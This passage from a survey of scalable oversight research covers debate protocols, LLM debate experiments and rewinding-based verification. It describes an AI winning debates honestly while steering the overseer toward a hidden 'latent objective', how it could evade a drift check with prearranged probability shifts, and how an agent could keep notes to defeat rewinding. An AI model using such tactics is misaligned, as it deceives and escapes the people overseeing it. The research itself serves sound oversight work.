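This is why the method needs *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A chain of ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to 10%. A conclusion that rests on many studies can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug then has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn it.

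Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debate moves from a claim to one of its parts. The largest possible reward in the last round is 1. For a dishonest prover, some estimator with a comparable amount of computation can hold its average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. (A July 2026 revision fixed an error in how the paper had defined stability.)

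When d is 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so training on fragile arguments would need many more debates. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

Without stability, the protocol is still safe but less useful. It will reject a true claim if the prover knows only fragile arguments for it. This is a serious limitation for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for the mathematical parts and debate for the rest. They leave it to future experiments to show whether language models can learn to debate this way.

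### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models have tested much simpler debates, with mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles. A second copy of the model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with letting the first model defend its solution without a critic.

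The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
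| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting right ones noticeably more often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

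Rebuttals made almost no difference, since the judge did as well after reading the critic's opening statement as after the full debate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for labeling an answer right or wrong, a single independent critique can replace the debate and uses fewer resources. Their results support giving the judge a capable critic, but the experiment didn't test the step-by-step search that the theory depends on. The models also argued for what they believed and weren't trained to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one of them tries to hide an error.

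*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. People corrected their judgments after a debate, and those with lower confidence benefited more. Weaker models used as judges mostly showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Neither result is strong evidence by itself, because the fall could be due to chance and, with so many experiments, a few would show an effect as large as the rise even if debate did nothing.

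### Winning honestly while steering the overseer

Even if debate always leads to the right verdict, it may let an AI influence what else the overseer learns. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The AI arguing that it is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. It wins without saying anything false and also encourages a conclusion the overseer never asked about. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, call the AI's second aim, here to suggest the owner was negligent, a latent objective.

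The debate with uncertain human judgments must tolerate small errors in the AI's probabilities. This lets the AI shift every probability by a small amount Δ, upwards to convey one hidden message and downwards to convey the opposite. If Δ is below a quarter of the tolerance, the AI's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be with exact probabilities.

After T rounds, the debate has revealed a share of the hidden message at least proportional to Δ²T, until it has revealed the whole message. With K at 1, the AI can shift its probabilities by a Δ of at most about 0.0004 without detection, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. A practical debate with a looser tolerance would leak much faster. If the AI could shift its probabilities by 0.05, Δ²T would reach 1 after 400 rounds.

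The theorem measures how much information the record contains. It doesn't show that the overseer would notice the message or be misled by it, and some extra information may be useful to her. The concern is that a guarantee about the verdict gives her no control over this second channel.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a persistent drift as well as to a single wrong probability. The overseer averages the differences between the AI's probabilities and people's judgments over the last N rounds, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. She rules against the AI if the average is too far from zero. Random errors tend to cancel out, so she can divide the tolerance for one round by √N, which makes it a tenth as large over 100 rounds.

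In their model, an AI that argues for a true claim without shifting its probabilities still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that persistently shifts them by at least four times the new tolerance wins less than 1% of the time. But the overseer has to collect human judgments for every round in the window. The check also depends on the errors having the same sign, so an AI could evade it by shifting some probabilities up and others down in a prearranged pattern that keeps the average near zero. It also wouldn't detect an AI that reports every probability correctly but chooses evidence that favours its second aim.

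### Questioning one AI without letting it remember

Debate also fails if neither AI tells the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways to verify a single AI's computation without an honest opponent, but these methods require much more work from the overseer than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by resetting the AI, as the replay method does with research agents. The overseer saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. The AI can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

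The method checks whether an AI has correctly carried out a specified computation that uses many human judgments:

1. The AI carries out the computation and fixes a complete record of the steps and judgments. An error-correcting code spreads the information through the record, so that two different records differ in many places.
2. The overseer asks for a few entries and uses them to check that the record is consistent and leads to the claimed answer. Before each question, she returns the AI to the moment when it fixed the record.
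3. She draws some of the recorded human judgments at random and compares them with what people actually say.
4. She accepts the answer only if every check succeeds.

The guarantee applies to computations whose answer stays the same even if a share ε of the human judgments is wrong. If the AI gives a wrong answer with a consistent record, it must have falsified more than that share, so random checks are likely to find a false judgment. With ε at 0.1, checking 18 judgments finds one at least 85% of the time. Counting every way the AI could cheat, the overseer accepts a wrong answer with probability at most one third, however powerful the AI is. Repeating the process seven times lowers this to less than one in 2,000.

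The total of 1,024 invoices doesn't qualify, because one wrong invoice changes it, so the overseer would have to check them all. But if the question is whether most of the invoices are from overseas, and two thirds are, almost a sixth could be wrong without changing the answer. About 11 checks would then be enough for one run. Rewinding therefore doesn't replace an opponent who can find a single decisive error.

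After a one-time preparation for each computation, the overseer's work depends mainly on 1/ε and the lengths of the question and answer. The AI's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues tested the method on majority votes by an image classifier that saw six pixels at a time. With about 67 million votes, the overseer's program consulted the classifier only 80 times and took about an eighth as long as a direct count. Its chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. The AI's work took about 59 times as long as a direct count.

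The researchers acknowledge that this task didn't need their method, because the overseer could have estimated the majority by sampling a similar number of votes. They also chose images for which the majority was fairly clear. The method would be more useful when a computation processes the judgments further or uses some of them to decide which questions to ask next, but they didn't test such cases.

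The guarantee also fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An agent that writes to a file or messages another system could use that record to find out what she asked before. To prevent this, she would have to restore everything the agent can read, or cut off its access to the outside world during questioning.
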